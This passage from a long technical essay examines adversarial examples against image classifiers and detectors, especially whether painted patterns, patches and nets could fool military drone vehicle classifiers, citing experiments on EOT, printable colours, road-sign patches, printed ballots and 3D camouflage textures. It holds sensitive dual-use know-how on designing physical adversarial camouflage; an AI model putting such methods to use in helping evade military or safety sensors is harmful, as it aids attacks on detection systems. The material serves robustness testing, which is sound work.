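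### Boundaries that are not flat

Deep networks have curved boundaries, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how much the curvature can help. If any classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ·Ψ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other boundary with the same error rate keeps the typical noisy copy further from an error. Moving errors beyond this limit requires a lower error rate in noise.

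The theorem applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the clean image itself. In principle, a classifier could be right about every image within a distance of 5.7 from a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about every image farther away. It would err on about 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the share that falls beyond that distance. A typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from an error, but the clean image would be 5.7 from one. Measurements are needed to show whether real classifiers behave like this.

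Ford and colleagues measured how errors in random noise relate to the distance to the nearest error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance was close to what the flat-boundary formula predicts. On one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise at σ = 0.08 made the model classify it as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the noise error rate for one class is a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any class.

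Ford and colleagues also attacked noisy images, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. All five models were already close to the theoretical limit. For clean images, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model departed furthest from the flat-boundary line, with errors further away than the formula predicts. But it also tolerated more noise before its error rate reached 1%, and they attribute most of its gain against small perturbations to that tolerance.

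The symptom claim is therefore well supported for these models. Their measured errors in noise are enough to explain an error at a distance of 0.23.

### Ordinary errors of other kinds

Ford and colleagues also used a benchmark with many kinds of corruption, not only noise, and five levels of severity for each. The table gives average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images for an ordinary model, an adversarially trained one and one trained on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1).

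| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Training on noise and adversarial training both improve accuracy under noise and JPEG compression but reduce it in fog and low contrast. The results for blur are mixed. Both models beat the ordinary one on glass blur, but on the benchmark's other four kinds of blur, the noise-trained model does worse than the ordinary one on all four and the adversarially trained model does slightly worse on two. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained model's accuracy falls to 55%, against 86% for the ordinary model. Haze, dust and smoke also lower contrast, so a buyer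 who chose a vehicle classifier by its robust accuracy might get one that does worse on a smoky battlefield. These results come from simulated effects on thumbnails, so somebody would have to repeat the comparison with real sensors.

A classifier can also score well against norm-bounded attacks without being more robust in general. For example, the MNIST classifier that Gilmer and colleagues defeated by changing backgrounds did worse in noise than an ordinary classifier when Ford and colleagues tested both. Its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary classifier, in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, and 27.5% against 81.4% when random specks covered part of the image. It seems to have learned to round every pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes on handwritten digits but is little use otherwise.

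Perhaps the most worrying result for a weapon involved no attacker. An ImageNet model trained on noisy images was 57% accurate at the benchmark's heaviest noise setting when the noise was added to images in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published version of the same noisy images, which had been saved as JPEG files. People can barely see the difference between the two versions. Video links routinely compress images, so a designer would want to know about this sort of failure even if no enemy exploits it.

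### What paint can reach

The derivation assumes that every entry can change independently, which isn't possible with paint. Suppose a crew can only set the brightness of 100 panels on a vehicle, which gives them 100 directions in which to move an image with 150,528 entries. On a flat boundary, the nearest error they can reach is at distance d/c, where c measures how well their directions line up with the shortest path to the boundary and equals 1 if they can follow that path exactly. For randomly oriented directions, c is about √(100/150,528), or 0.026, so the distance to the nearest reachable error rises from 0.23 to about 9.

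The crew isn't limited to small pixel changes, though. If the vehicle covers 50 × 50 pixels and the paint shifts all 7,500 color values by 0.2, the image moves a Euclidean distance of 0.2 × √7,500, or about 17, which may be enough to change the classifier's output.

This is only a rough calculation. Real classifiers probably respond more to large patches of brightness on a vehicle than to random directions, which would favour the crew. However, Ford and colleagues searched for errors only up to a distance of 1 from clean images, and the boundary may not stay flat out to 9. The distance to the nearest error is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to whether paint will work. A model could have an error at 0.23 that no paint can produce, or it could have no error within 1 and still fail when a net covers the vehicle.

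### Features that people overlook

Ford and colleagues explain why a model that misclassifies noisy images also misclassifies images very close to the original, but not why it misclassifies noisy images in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and suggest that images contain faint patterns that really do predict the class. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model uses these patterns alongside shapes and colours.

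They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when each image x is given the permitted perturbation δ that makes y·f(x + δ) smallest. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps classify clean images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class with a small change.

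Ilyas and colleagues tested whether models can learn from such features alone:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, say of a cat, they picked a class at random, say bird, and added a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 to push the classifier towards "bird".
3. They stored the picture, which still looked like a cat, under the label "bird".
4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

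Almost every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. The classifier trained on it still scored 63.3% on ordinary photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in real pictures of birds.

In a harder version, every picture of one class got the label of the next class on the list. A model that learned the visible content would then label clean cats as the next class and score close to zero, but the accuracy was 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the harder one.

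In a second experiment, the reverse of the first, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the originals. The gain does not last at larger budgets. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the procedure, their model had 2.0% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained model. They concluded that the new model had gone back to using non-robust features.

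If different models learn the same faint patterns, a perturbation computed on one should fool others, and it often does. An enemy who never captures the classifier might train a substitute on similar pictures and use it to compute the perturbation. They would still need a way to add the perturbation to the digital image.

### Patterns, bugs and rival explanations

Some adversarial examples don't use shared patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one model but not nearly identical ones. When Crawford and colleagues trained new classifiers on such images, accuracy on ordinary photographs was no better than guessing, at 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones. They call such cases adversarial bugs.

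To see how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 model from different random starts and checked whether successful attacks on the original changed the copies' outputs. About 40% of the attacks hardly affected the copies at a budget of 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. So at the usual budget of 8/255, PGD on an ordinary model finds almost only weaknesses that the copies share. This doesn't quite prove that the weaknesses come from the data, because the copies also had the same architecture and training method.

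The bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked model correctly classified about 86% of the bug images again, while ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. The model had seen the same kinds of change in training. But a camera on a moving drone changes images more than this, so a weakness that disappears after a slight tilt is a poor guide to what an enemy on the ground can exploit.

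People can evidently pick up some of the "features humans ignore," even if they don't use them to decide what a picture shows. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They scored well above chance on most of the images.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted and propose another. A network may store more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the feature that matters. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Their evidence from a real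 image network is indirect. They argue that overlap could also explain the relabelling result, because an attack would activate useful parts of the network in unusual combinations.

The evidence shows only that ordinary models respond strongly to faint patterns, and that at least some of those patterns predict the class in the data. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical scans. Infrared and radar images of vehicles may well contain such patterns too, but that would need its own test. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs from the same collection as the training set, so their results don't show whether the patterns still predict the class elsewhere. This matters to a military buyer because a pattern that comes from one camera or one proving ground will predict "tank" well in the archive and stop working in another country.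 Poor robust accuracy is consistent with that problem, but also with a harmless reliance on fine texture.

### Errors outside the space of real images

Small perturbations may also work because they produce images unlike any in the world or the training set. Natural images lie on what is called a data manifold, a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Nobody knows exactly where this surface lies for photographs, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, made a dataset for which its location is known.

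In one experiment, a standard network classified images by whether the curve they showed crossed itself. A formula with 1,200 random settings generated each curve, and a program computed the correct label. After training on about 66 million images, the network reached 98.75% accuracy. A PGD attack on the pixels, with an L2 budget of 0.15, cut this to 12.86% through changes that are very hard to see.

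Kindermans and Staats then used PGD to change the 1,200 settings instead of the pixels, so that every attacked image was a real curve, and recomputed the true answer after each attack. The most damaging of the nine budgets they tried left accuracy at 94.8%, an error rate of about 5% on the manifold, compared with 87% for the pixel attack. The remaining errors tended to be on curves that people also found hard to judge.

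Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The model learned to classify points correctly in a thick layer around the manifold, and its accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%. This fits the link that Ford and colleagues found between noise and small perturbations.

Noise training had helped much less on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on curves, and even for curves the benefit shrank at higher resolution. Accuracy under attack was 88.52% on 120 × 120 images of curves with the same change per pixel. Kindermans and Staats expect that models trained on a larger, cleaner version of ImageNet would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

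These results don't necessarily conflict with the relabelling experiment. A perturbation could add a pattern typical of birds to a photo of a cat and still produce an image no camera would. But the results do weaken the argument from small perturbations to physical attacks. If most of the errors that PGD finds require images no camera could take, a crew with paint can't cause those errors. A painted tank may still look unlike every vehicle in the training set, which gives the crew a different way to produce unfamiliar images, one that pixel tests hardly explore.

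### Small perturbations as an easy test

*Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a post on the AI safety forum Alignment Forum, argues that a problem can be worth solving because nobody understands it, even if no attacker would ever exploit it, and that the media and policy people often miss this distinction. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini makes a similar point about an image of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He says that this "is not a real threat" but shows how easily people can make models fail in settings that do matter. In his 2021 slides, he had already said that he cared less about whether a defence is robust than about whether it teaches researchers something new.

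A further argument is that small perturbations are an easy test for the defender. They don't change the picture's content, so nobody disputes the right answer, and the defender knows the attack's short, precise rules in advance. Yet after more than a decade of work, the best models still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. If researchers can't secure a model against such simple changes, they probably can't secure it against paint, smoke and wreckage, whose effects nobody can define precisely.

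This seems right as a judgment about the state of the art, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a classifier that will withstand whatever an enemy does. It is much weaker as a judgment about one classifier, for a couple of reasons.

The test is easy for people but hard for a classifier, because PGD searches for the worst of an enormous number of directions. On ImageNet, a change of length 5 can be almost invisible. Using the flat-boundary formula, which relies on the inverse normal function, Ford and colleagues calculate that keeping errors farther away than that would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ in noise at σ = 0.6. A classifier could therefore be very reliable by any normal engineering standard and still fail the test.

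Nearly all ordinary models fail the test, so it does little to distinguish them. If half of 100 ordinary classifiers would work well in the field, and all 100 score 0% under PGD, then a classifier that scores 0% still has a 50% chance of working well. The test can separate models only once some of them have had training that raises the score, and that training also changes how they behave in fog and noise. Whether it helps against physical attacks has to be tested separately.

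### What a poor score proves

Suppose a vehicle classifier correctly labels 95% of clean test images but none of them after a white-box PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The attack proves that every one of those test images has a misclassified neighbour within eight brightness steps per pixel value. It also shows that someone who has the model and can alter the digital image can find these neighbours. Both findings hold whichever theory of adversarial examples is correct.

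The tester may also suspect that the model is sensitive to noise. If PGD typically finds the nearest error at an L2 distance of 0.23, a flat boundary implies an error rate of Ψ(−0.23/σ). That is 1% at σ = 0.1, about two in a million at σ = 0.05 and effectively zero at σ = 0.02, or five brightness steps. The real rates would be higher if PGD missed closer errors. The same nearby error can therefore matter a lot with a grainy night camera and hardly at all with a clean daylight one. Adding noise to the test images and counting mistakes measures the error rate directly, and takes far less computation than a thorough attack. Ford and colleagues recommend such tests alongside norm-bounded ones, partly because every failed defence they examined had also failed to improve accuracy in noise.

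If the perturbations also fool separately trained models, an enemy with access to the digital image may not need the original model. The score doesn't measure how often a classifier errs on painted or netted vehicles, or show which of two classifiers handles them better. It also doesn't show that an enemy who can't alter the digital image could cause any of the errors that PGD found.

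## From a painted surface to pixels

An enemy who can't alter the digital image has to change something in front of the camera. That change reaches the model's input through the imaging chain, which consists of light, air, optics, sensor, compression and resizing. Most of these stages weaken a painted pattern or remove its fine detail, and a vehicle crew controls little beyond the paint.

### Paint, light and angle

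Paint changes how much light a surface reflects. A matt black might reflect 5% of the light and a good white 85%, so a painter has a narrower range than an intruder who can set pixels anywhere from 0 to 1. On a glossy surface, the sun's reflection can hide whatever is painted underneath. The bidirectional reflectance distribution function fully describes how a surface reflects light, giving the ratio of reflected to incoming light for every wavelength, lighting direction and camera direction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, build this function into the renderer they use to design vehicle camouflage. A thermal infrared camera mostly records heat that the surface emits, so a printed pattern may not show up at all.

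The light reaching the camera is roughly the reflectance times the illumination. A shadow that halves the light on a vehicle also halves the difference between the light and dark parts of its paint. Automatic exposure can correct for a dull day, but it does little to correct for the shadow on one vehicle in a sunny field. Low sun also shifts the colours, and shadows from branches add edges.

Viewing angle then compresses the pattern, because a flat panel seen at an angle θ from straight on appears at only cos θ times its true length in one direction. To a drone 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10 cm square on a flat roof looks 5 cm deep, and at 10 degrees less than 2 cm. Curved panels compress different parts of the pattern by different amounts, and anything on the far side of the vehicle is out of view.

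### Air, lens and sensor

Haze scatters light out of the path to the camera and adds stray light. By one standard definition, visibility is the distance over which 5% of a beam gets through. If visibility is 2 km, a pattern keeps about 55% of its contrast at 400 m and 22% at 1 km. Haze weakens coarse and fine patterns about equally.

Blur from imperfect focus, turbulent air and movement removes the finest detail first. A drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 4 cm during a 1/500-second exposure, which smears out detail smaller than this along the direction of flight unless the camera mount compensates.

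The sensor then divides the picture into pixels, each of which records the average light over a patch of ground. For example, a camera with a 60-degree field of view, looking straight down from a height D, sees a strip of ground 2D·tan 30° wide, or about 1.15D. The table shows how many pixels span each 10 cm repeat of a pattern when the frame is 1,920 pixels wide, and how many remain if the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide before running the model.

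| Height | Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels per 10 cm repeat | After shrinking to 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ft | 1.8 cm | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 200 ft | 3.7 cm | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 400 ft | 7.3 cm | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A camera needs more than two pixels per repeat to resolve a repeating pattern. At 100 ft the full frame has well over two, and averaging within pixels reduces a smooth pattern's contrast by only about 5%. At 400 ft it has only 1.4. About a third of the contrast remains, but the pattern appears as coarser stripes that seem to repeat about every 27 cm. After the image is shrunk, even the view from 100 ft has too few pixels per repeat.

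Larger patterns fare much better, since a block of colour 1 m wide still covers almost 14 pixels from 400 ft. A longer lens helps patterns of any size. With a 10-degree field of view, the 10 cm repeat covers about 9 pixels from the same height. The crew choosing the paint usually knows neither the camera's lens nor its height. In drone flights for RAND, a US research institute, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues found that printed patches lost their effect above about 100 ft (*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*).

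The same calculation shows how little of a computed pattern reaches the model. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give the number of pattern cells that fall within one image pixel as

ρ = R·g / s,

where R is the number of cells along one side of the decal, s the length of that side and g the ground covered by one pixel. Their decal has 256 cells along a 2 m side, and each pixel covers 5.6 cm, so ρ is about 7.2. The decal spans roughly 36 pixels, and some 51 cells blend into each of them. An attacker who optimizes all 65,536 cells separately is mostly adjusting detail that the camera averages away. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blur the pattern during optimization, which limits the search to detail that the camera can record.

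Unlike blur, sensor noise leaves the pattern in place and adds random changes on top. A person may no longer see a faint pattern under the noise, but a model that adds up evidence over many pixels can still respond to it. Cameras lose more colour detail than brightness detail because most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels.

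### Compression and resizing

Video links and image files discard information to save space. JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the finest detail in each block least precisely, often after halving the resolution of the colours. This removes much of a finely tuned pattern and adds faint block edges. The software then resizes the frame to fit the model's input. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that this resizing, like distance and viewing angle, causes scale changes that always weaken the adversarial signal.

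*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that most pixels change from one camera frame to the next even when the scene is motionless, and that printed stickers differ considerably from their digital originals. It concludes that attackers should optimize patches with a real camera in the loop, which would add a lot of work.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced a measure of these losses in 2016 called the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that a model no longer misclassifies after a given transformation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that images optimized to withstand random noise also had lower destruction rates under other transformations. An attacker can therefore prepare, to some extent, for the changes the imaging chain makes.

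### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to prepare comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Before their work, Kurakin and colleagues had shown that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone from almost straight on. Small changes of angle often undid the effect. Athalye and colleagues simulated the changes during optimization and looked for one pattern that works on average across all of them. They call this expectation over transformation, or EOT. It maximizes, over the altered pattern x′,

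E[ log P(k | t(x′)) − λ·‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ],

where the average E runs over transformations t drawn from a chosen distribution T. The parts are:

- x is the original surface pattern, and t(x) is the image a camera would take of it under one particular combination of pose, distance, light and noise.
- P(k | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to k, the wrong class the attacker wants, when it sees the altered object under those conditions.
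- LAB is a way of coding colours so that distances roughly match the differences people see. The second term therefore penalizes visible changes, and λ sets how heavily.

Averaging over every possible view is impossible, so at each step the attack draws a new sample of views and follows their average gradient. For a solid object, each view is a computer rendering of the object with the current pattern on its surface.

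Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to make an image classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball designed to be labeled an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many angles. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16% and was right in 2%. For the baseball, the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier had identified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The experiment showed that optimized attacks can still work when photographed by a real camera.

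The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The distribution covered any rotation, lighting from half to twice the normal level and sizeable colour errors, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. A drone descending from 400 ft to 100 ft changes its distance by a factor of four. The attacker also controlled the object's entire surface and knew the classifier's internals.

A pattern that must work across more kinds of views has to be more visible. Simulated solid objects needed, on average, about a hundred times as much colour change per pixel as flat images with a narrower set of transformations. No pattern works if the range of conditions is too wide. Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for views outside the distribution used to design the pattern, so a crew that prepares one for summer daylight cannot assume it will work in snow.

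Liu and colleagues regard EOT and realistic rendering as fairly mature ways to handle changes in lighting and viewpoint, and consider attacks on unknown models the harder problem. Other results suggest that the problem of lighting and viewpoint is not fully solved either, at least outside the laboratory.

### Colours a printer can make

A digital pattern may contain colours that no printer can reproduce, so many attacks add a non-printability score to the quantity they minimize. The score grows as the pattern's colours move away from a fixed list of printable ones. Attacks often also add a total-variation term, which penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring cells and so favours smooth patches of colour that a camera can pick up.

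Shrestha and colleagues replaced the fixed list with colours they measured by printing and scanning a 216-colour chart. They optimized one decal with the measured colours and another with an evenly spaced set of digital colours, keeping the 17 other settings the same. They tested both in simulation on 13 combinations of models and conditions, comparing each result with that of a control decal of the same size.

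Restricting the attack to measured, printable colours had mixed results. It raised the success rate against three of six models that label every pixel in an image, by 12 percentage points in one case, but lowered it against two of four object detectors and a model that finds objects from a text description. Having fewer or duller colours didn't explain the pattern, because palettes matched for number, lightness and saturation still gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, depending on their hues. Printability limits the colours an attacker can use, but it doesn't lower every attack's success by a fixed amount.

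The controls showed that most of the raw success against detectors came from having any object of that size on the roof. Neither set of colours improved on the control by more than 2.6 percentage points for any detector. Without such a control, testers can credit the optimization with an effect that a plain sheet might have had.

### The paint comes before the view

The attacker also has to choose the paint before knowing the view. PGD computes a perturbation for one finished image, in which the distance, light, background and sensor noise are already fixed. A vehicle's crew chooses one paint scheme and keeps it as the vehicle moves. In discussing testing, *AdvScene* (2026) notes that a patch stays the same once it is in place, and that whether it works depends on the camera's path, the target's pose, the distance and the surroundings. EOT improves the patch's design but doesn't measure how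 often the patch will work across those views.

Suppose a drone sees a vehicle from the front half the time and from above the other half. Paint scheme A causes errors in 60% of front views and 10% of overhead views, and scheme B does the reverse. An attacker who must commit to either scheme gets

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

An attacker who could choose the scheme after seeing the view would use A for front views and B for overhead ones, and would get 60% from either view. Painting half the vehicles with each scheme doesn't help, since the average is still 35%.

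In general, let s(a, v) be the error rate that scheme a causes from view v. The committed attacker gets the maximum over a of the average of s(a, v) over views. An attacker who chooses a scheme after learning the view gets the average over views of the maximum of s(a, v) over a, which is always at least as large. EOT is used to approximate the first number and PGD the second, so robust accuracy is measured against an attacker who, unlike any painter, knows the view before choosing.

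Intelligence about the enemy narrows the gap. If the crew knows that 80% of views will come from above, it can choose scheme B, which will cause errors 50% of the time. But a drone operator who recognizes scheme B can widen the gap again by flying round to the front, where the scheme causes errors only 10% of the time. The relevant figure depends on which side can still act after seeing what the other has done.

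### Realistic patches on road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of realistic conditions on a large scale with REAP, a collection of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. They worked out the perspective and lighting of each sign so that a program can draw any patch onto it as it would look in that photograph. They checked the method against 44 real signs, each photographed with and without a printed patch.

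They computed one patch for each type of sign, with full access to the detector, and tested it on signs they hadn't used to compute it. Three ordinary detectors missed or misclassified between 4% and 19% of signs without a patch. A 10-by-10-inch patch raised the error rates by 11 to 18 percentage points. Two 10-by-20-inch patches raised the rates to between 50% and 73%, but the two patches cover a large part of many signs and are plainly visible.

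Simpler tests can make patch attacks look much more effective. Many earlier studies pasted patches onto one clean drawing of a sign and varied only its position, rotation and background. When Hingun and colleagues did this with the 10-inch patch, the attack succeeded on 57% to 89% of the signs that the detectors had found, compared with 28% to 39% in a matching test on real signs. The simple test also didn't reliably rank the types of sign by how easy they were to attack. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. Leaving out the lighting correction raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for one detector and 14 for another, more than simplifying the geometry did.

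REAP also provides evidence that having to commit to a patch in advance makes attacks much less successful. Against one detector that had been trained to resist patches, a single patch per type of sign succeeded 5.1% of the time, while a separate patch for each individual sign succeeded 16.0% of the time. For a second detector, the figures were 17.7% and 28.2%. Committing in advance doesn't always make an attack weak, though. Hingun and colleagues cite earlier work in which one small perturbation per class succeeded more than 90% of the time, but that attacker could change every pixel in the image.

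These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Each patch was based on only 5 example images, or 50 in the simpler version of the test. Adding random colour changes and noise during optimization, a crude form of EOT, made almost no difference. Road signs are also flat and have standard designs, which may make them easier to detect than a muddy truck. A weapons tester can learn more from comparing the simple and realistic tests than from the success rates.

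### Small perturbations printed on paper

The ballot study directly tests whether norm-bounded perturbations survive a physical imaging chain. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images of ballot bubbles, 1,000 for each combination of four models, six attacks and six perturbation budgets. For the main comparison, they used budgets at which a panel of six election-security experts thought a voter wouldn't notice the noise. The table gives the share of bubbles each model still read correctly, first from the digital files and then after printing and scanning. The models are a simple linear classifier (SVM), two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and a transformer (CaiT).

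| Model | L-infinity: digital / paper | L2: digital / paper | L1: digital / paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% / 58.3% | 50.0% / 55.2% | 50.0% / 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% / 100% | 0.0% / 94.6% | 50.0% / 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% / 100% | 0.0% / 98.9% | 0.0% / 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% / 54.0% | 49.8% / 50.3% | 49.9% / 50.1% |

Many of the figures are close to 50% because half the bubbles were blank and half were filled, and an attack often flipped every bubble of one kind and none of the other.

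The two convolutional networks failed completely against digital L-infinity attacks but made no errors once the same images had been printed and scanned. They ranked worst of the four models on the digital images and best on the printed ones. The transformer did almost no better after printing. The imaging chain is therefore not a dependable protection, because its effect varies greatly between models.

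Kamal and colleagues emphasize that the most effective norm changed when the attacks were printed. In digital form, L2 and L-infinity attacks did the most damage overall, while on paper L1 was best against three of the four models and L2 was best against the SVM. But L1 had a large advantage only against VGG-16. Against the transformer it beat L2 by just two images in 1,000, and no attack achieved much against ResNet-20. The safer conclusion is that digital results don't predict which attack will work on paper. The usual measures of how faithfully the printer reproduced the noise didn't predict this either, since attacks that changed a single pixel had the lowest average printing error and were almost harmless.

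Scanning a printed page distorts an image about as little as any physical imaging process can. The page lies flat under the scanner's own lamp at a fixed distance. Kamal and colleagues also aligned the scans and cleaned them with a network trained to remove printing noise. The network may have removed some of the adversarial noise as well. An intruder who altered a drone's video after capture would avoid this kind of loss, while a crew with paint would face much more of it.

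### Tests with real cameras

Many tests with printed patches take place at very short range. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) photographed a patch on bottles from 40 to 54 cm. At 40 cm the detector labeled the bottle a chair, but at 54 cm it labeled one new bottle correctly, with a confidence of 0.81, and only misplaced the box. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found its patches most effective at 1 to 1.5 m, which it calls moderate distances. A drone at 100 ft is about 20 times further away than 1.5 m.

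Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around it. The strips worked best in the digital test, where they cut the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by up to 85.5%. The roof patch worked best outdoors, where it cut confidence by 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being visible more consistently. Simulating weather during optimization didn't reliably help and sometimes made the patches worse. A roof patch can evidently have a strong effect through a real camera, at least when the attacker knows the detector's internals.

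Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from printed decals, but their test was so small that the attack's true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the physical result doesn't contradict it.

### A patch compared with a pixel budget

Painted changes also differ greatly from norm-bounded ones in size. Suppose a painted area covers 20 × 20 pixels of a 224 × 224 colour image, or 0.8% of its 50,176 pixels, and changes every colour value there by 0.5, half the range from black to white. With three colour values in each of the 400 pixels, the change affects 1,200 values and has an L2 size of 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17.3.

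The patch exceeds an L-infinity budget of 8/255 sixteenfold. It also exceeds the largest L2 size that budget permits, which is 12.2, reached when all 150,528 values change by 8/255. A perfect score at 8/255 therefore doesn't show whether a model can withstand this small patch.

The comparison reverses under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The patch totals 600, while the full-image perturbation can reach about 4,700. If a linear classifier had weights of equal magnitude, the full-image perturbation would move its score almost eight times as far as the patch. An attacker who makes small pixel changes can alter the sky, the road and the trees, whereas one who uses paint can alter only the vehicle and perhaps the ground beside it.

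The norm-bounded attacker knows more than a crew with paint would, and its changes are smaller than the crew could make. It sees the finished image before choosing a change and can adjust every pixel, but it can't make even a small part of the vehicle much darker. Raising ε enough to allow a dark patch would also allow equally large changes everywhere else, enough to turn the whole picture grey. A better model of the crew would limit where they can make changes, which colours they can use and how fine the changes can be, and would fix the pattern before sampling the views of the vehicle.

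## Paint, patches and nets

A crew can repaint its vehicle, attach printed sheets to it, or hang nets and branches over it. These methods differ in how much of the vehicle they alter, how long they take and which sensors they affect, so a test needs separate limits for each method.

### Paint over the whole vehicle

Researchers design vehicle-wide paint schemes in software because they can't repaint a car thousands of times. They start with a 3D model of the vehicle and a texture, a flat image that wraps around the model. Liu and colleagues took street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, and recorded the camera position and lighting for each. They rendered the painted car under the same conditions, placed it in the scene, and tested whether four object detectors could find it. The optimizer then used expectation over transformation to find a texture that lowered the detectors' confidence.

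The optimizer has to calculate how each spot of paint affects a detector's confidence. Ordinary renderers switch abruptly from one surface to the next at edges, which leaves no usable gradient there, so Liu and colleagues used a renderer that blends surfaces gradually.

The simulation used 8 camera distances (5 to 40 m), 6 elevation angles (0 to 50 degrees), 36 directions around the car and 4 kinds of daylight. Combining them all gives 6,912 views per location. For the physical test, Liu and colleagues covered a 1:18 model car in printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances. The table gives the share of images in which the detector's confidence fell below 50%.

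| Detectors attacked | Simulator | 1:18 model |
|---|---|---|
| The four used to compute the texture | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Other transformer detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The texture did slightly worse against the four detectors used to compute it than against the others, probably because Liu and colleagues picked four that respond to very different features. An enemy may therefore not need a captured copy of the detector, though a detector trained on military vehicles might behave differently.

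Liu and colleagues attribute the decline of 9 to 11 percentage points mainly to differences between the simulated streets and the physical test scenes. A full-sized vehicle would probably show a larger decline. At this scale, a 4.5 m car is 25 cm long and looks as large from 2 m away as the real car would from 36 m, but 2 m of air contains hardly any haze, and the film on the model is new and free of mud. Scale models are common in this research. *CNCA* (2024), for example, compares two 1:12 model cars, one plain and one camouflaged.

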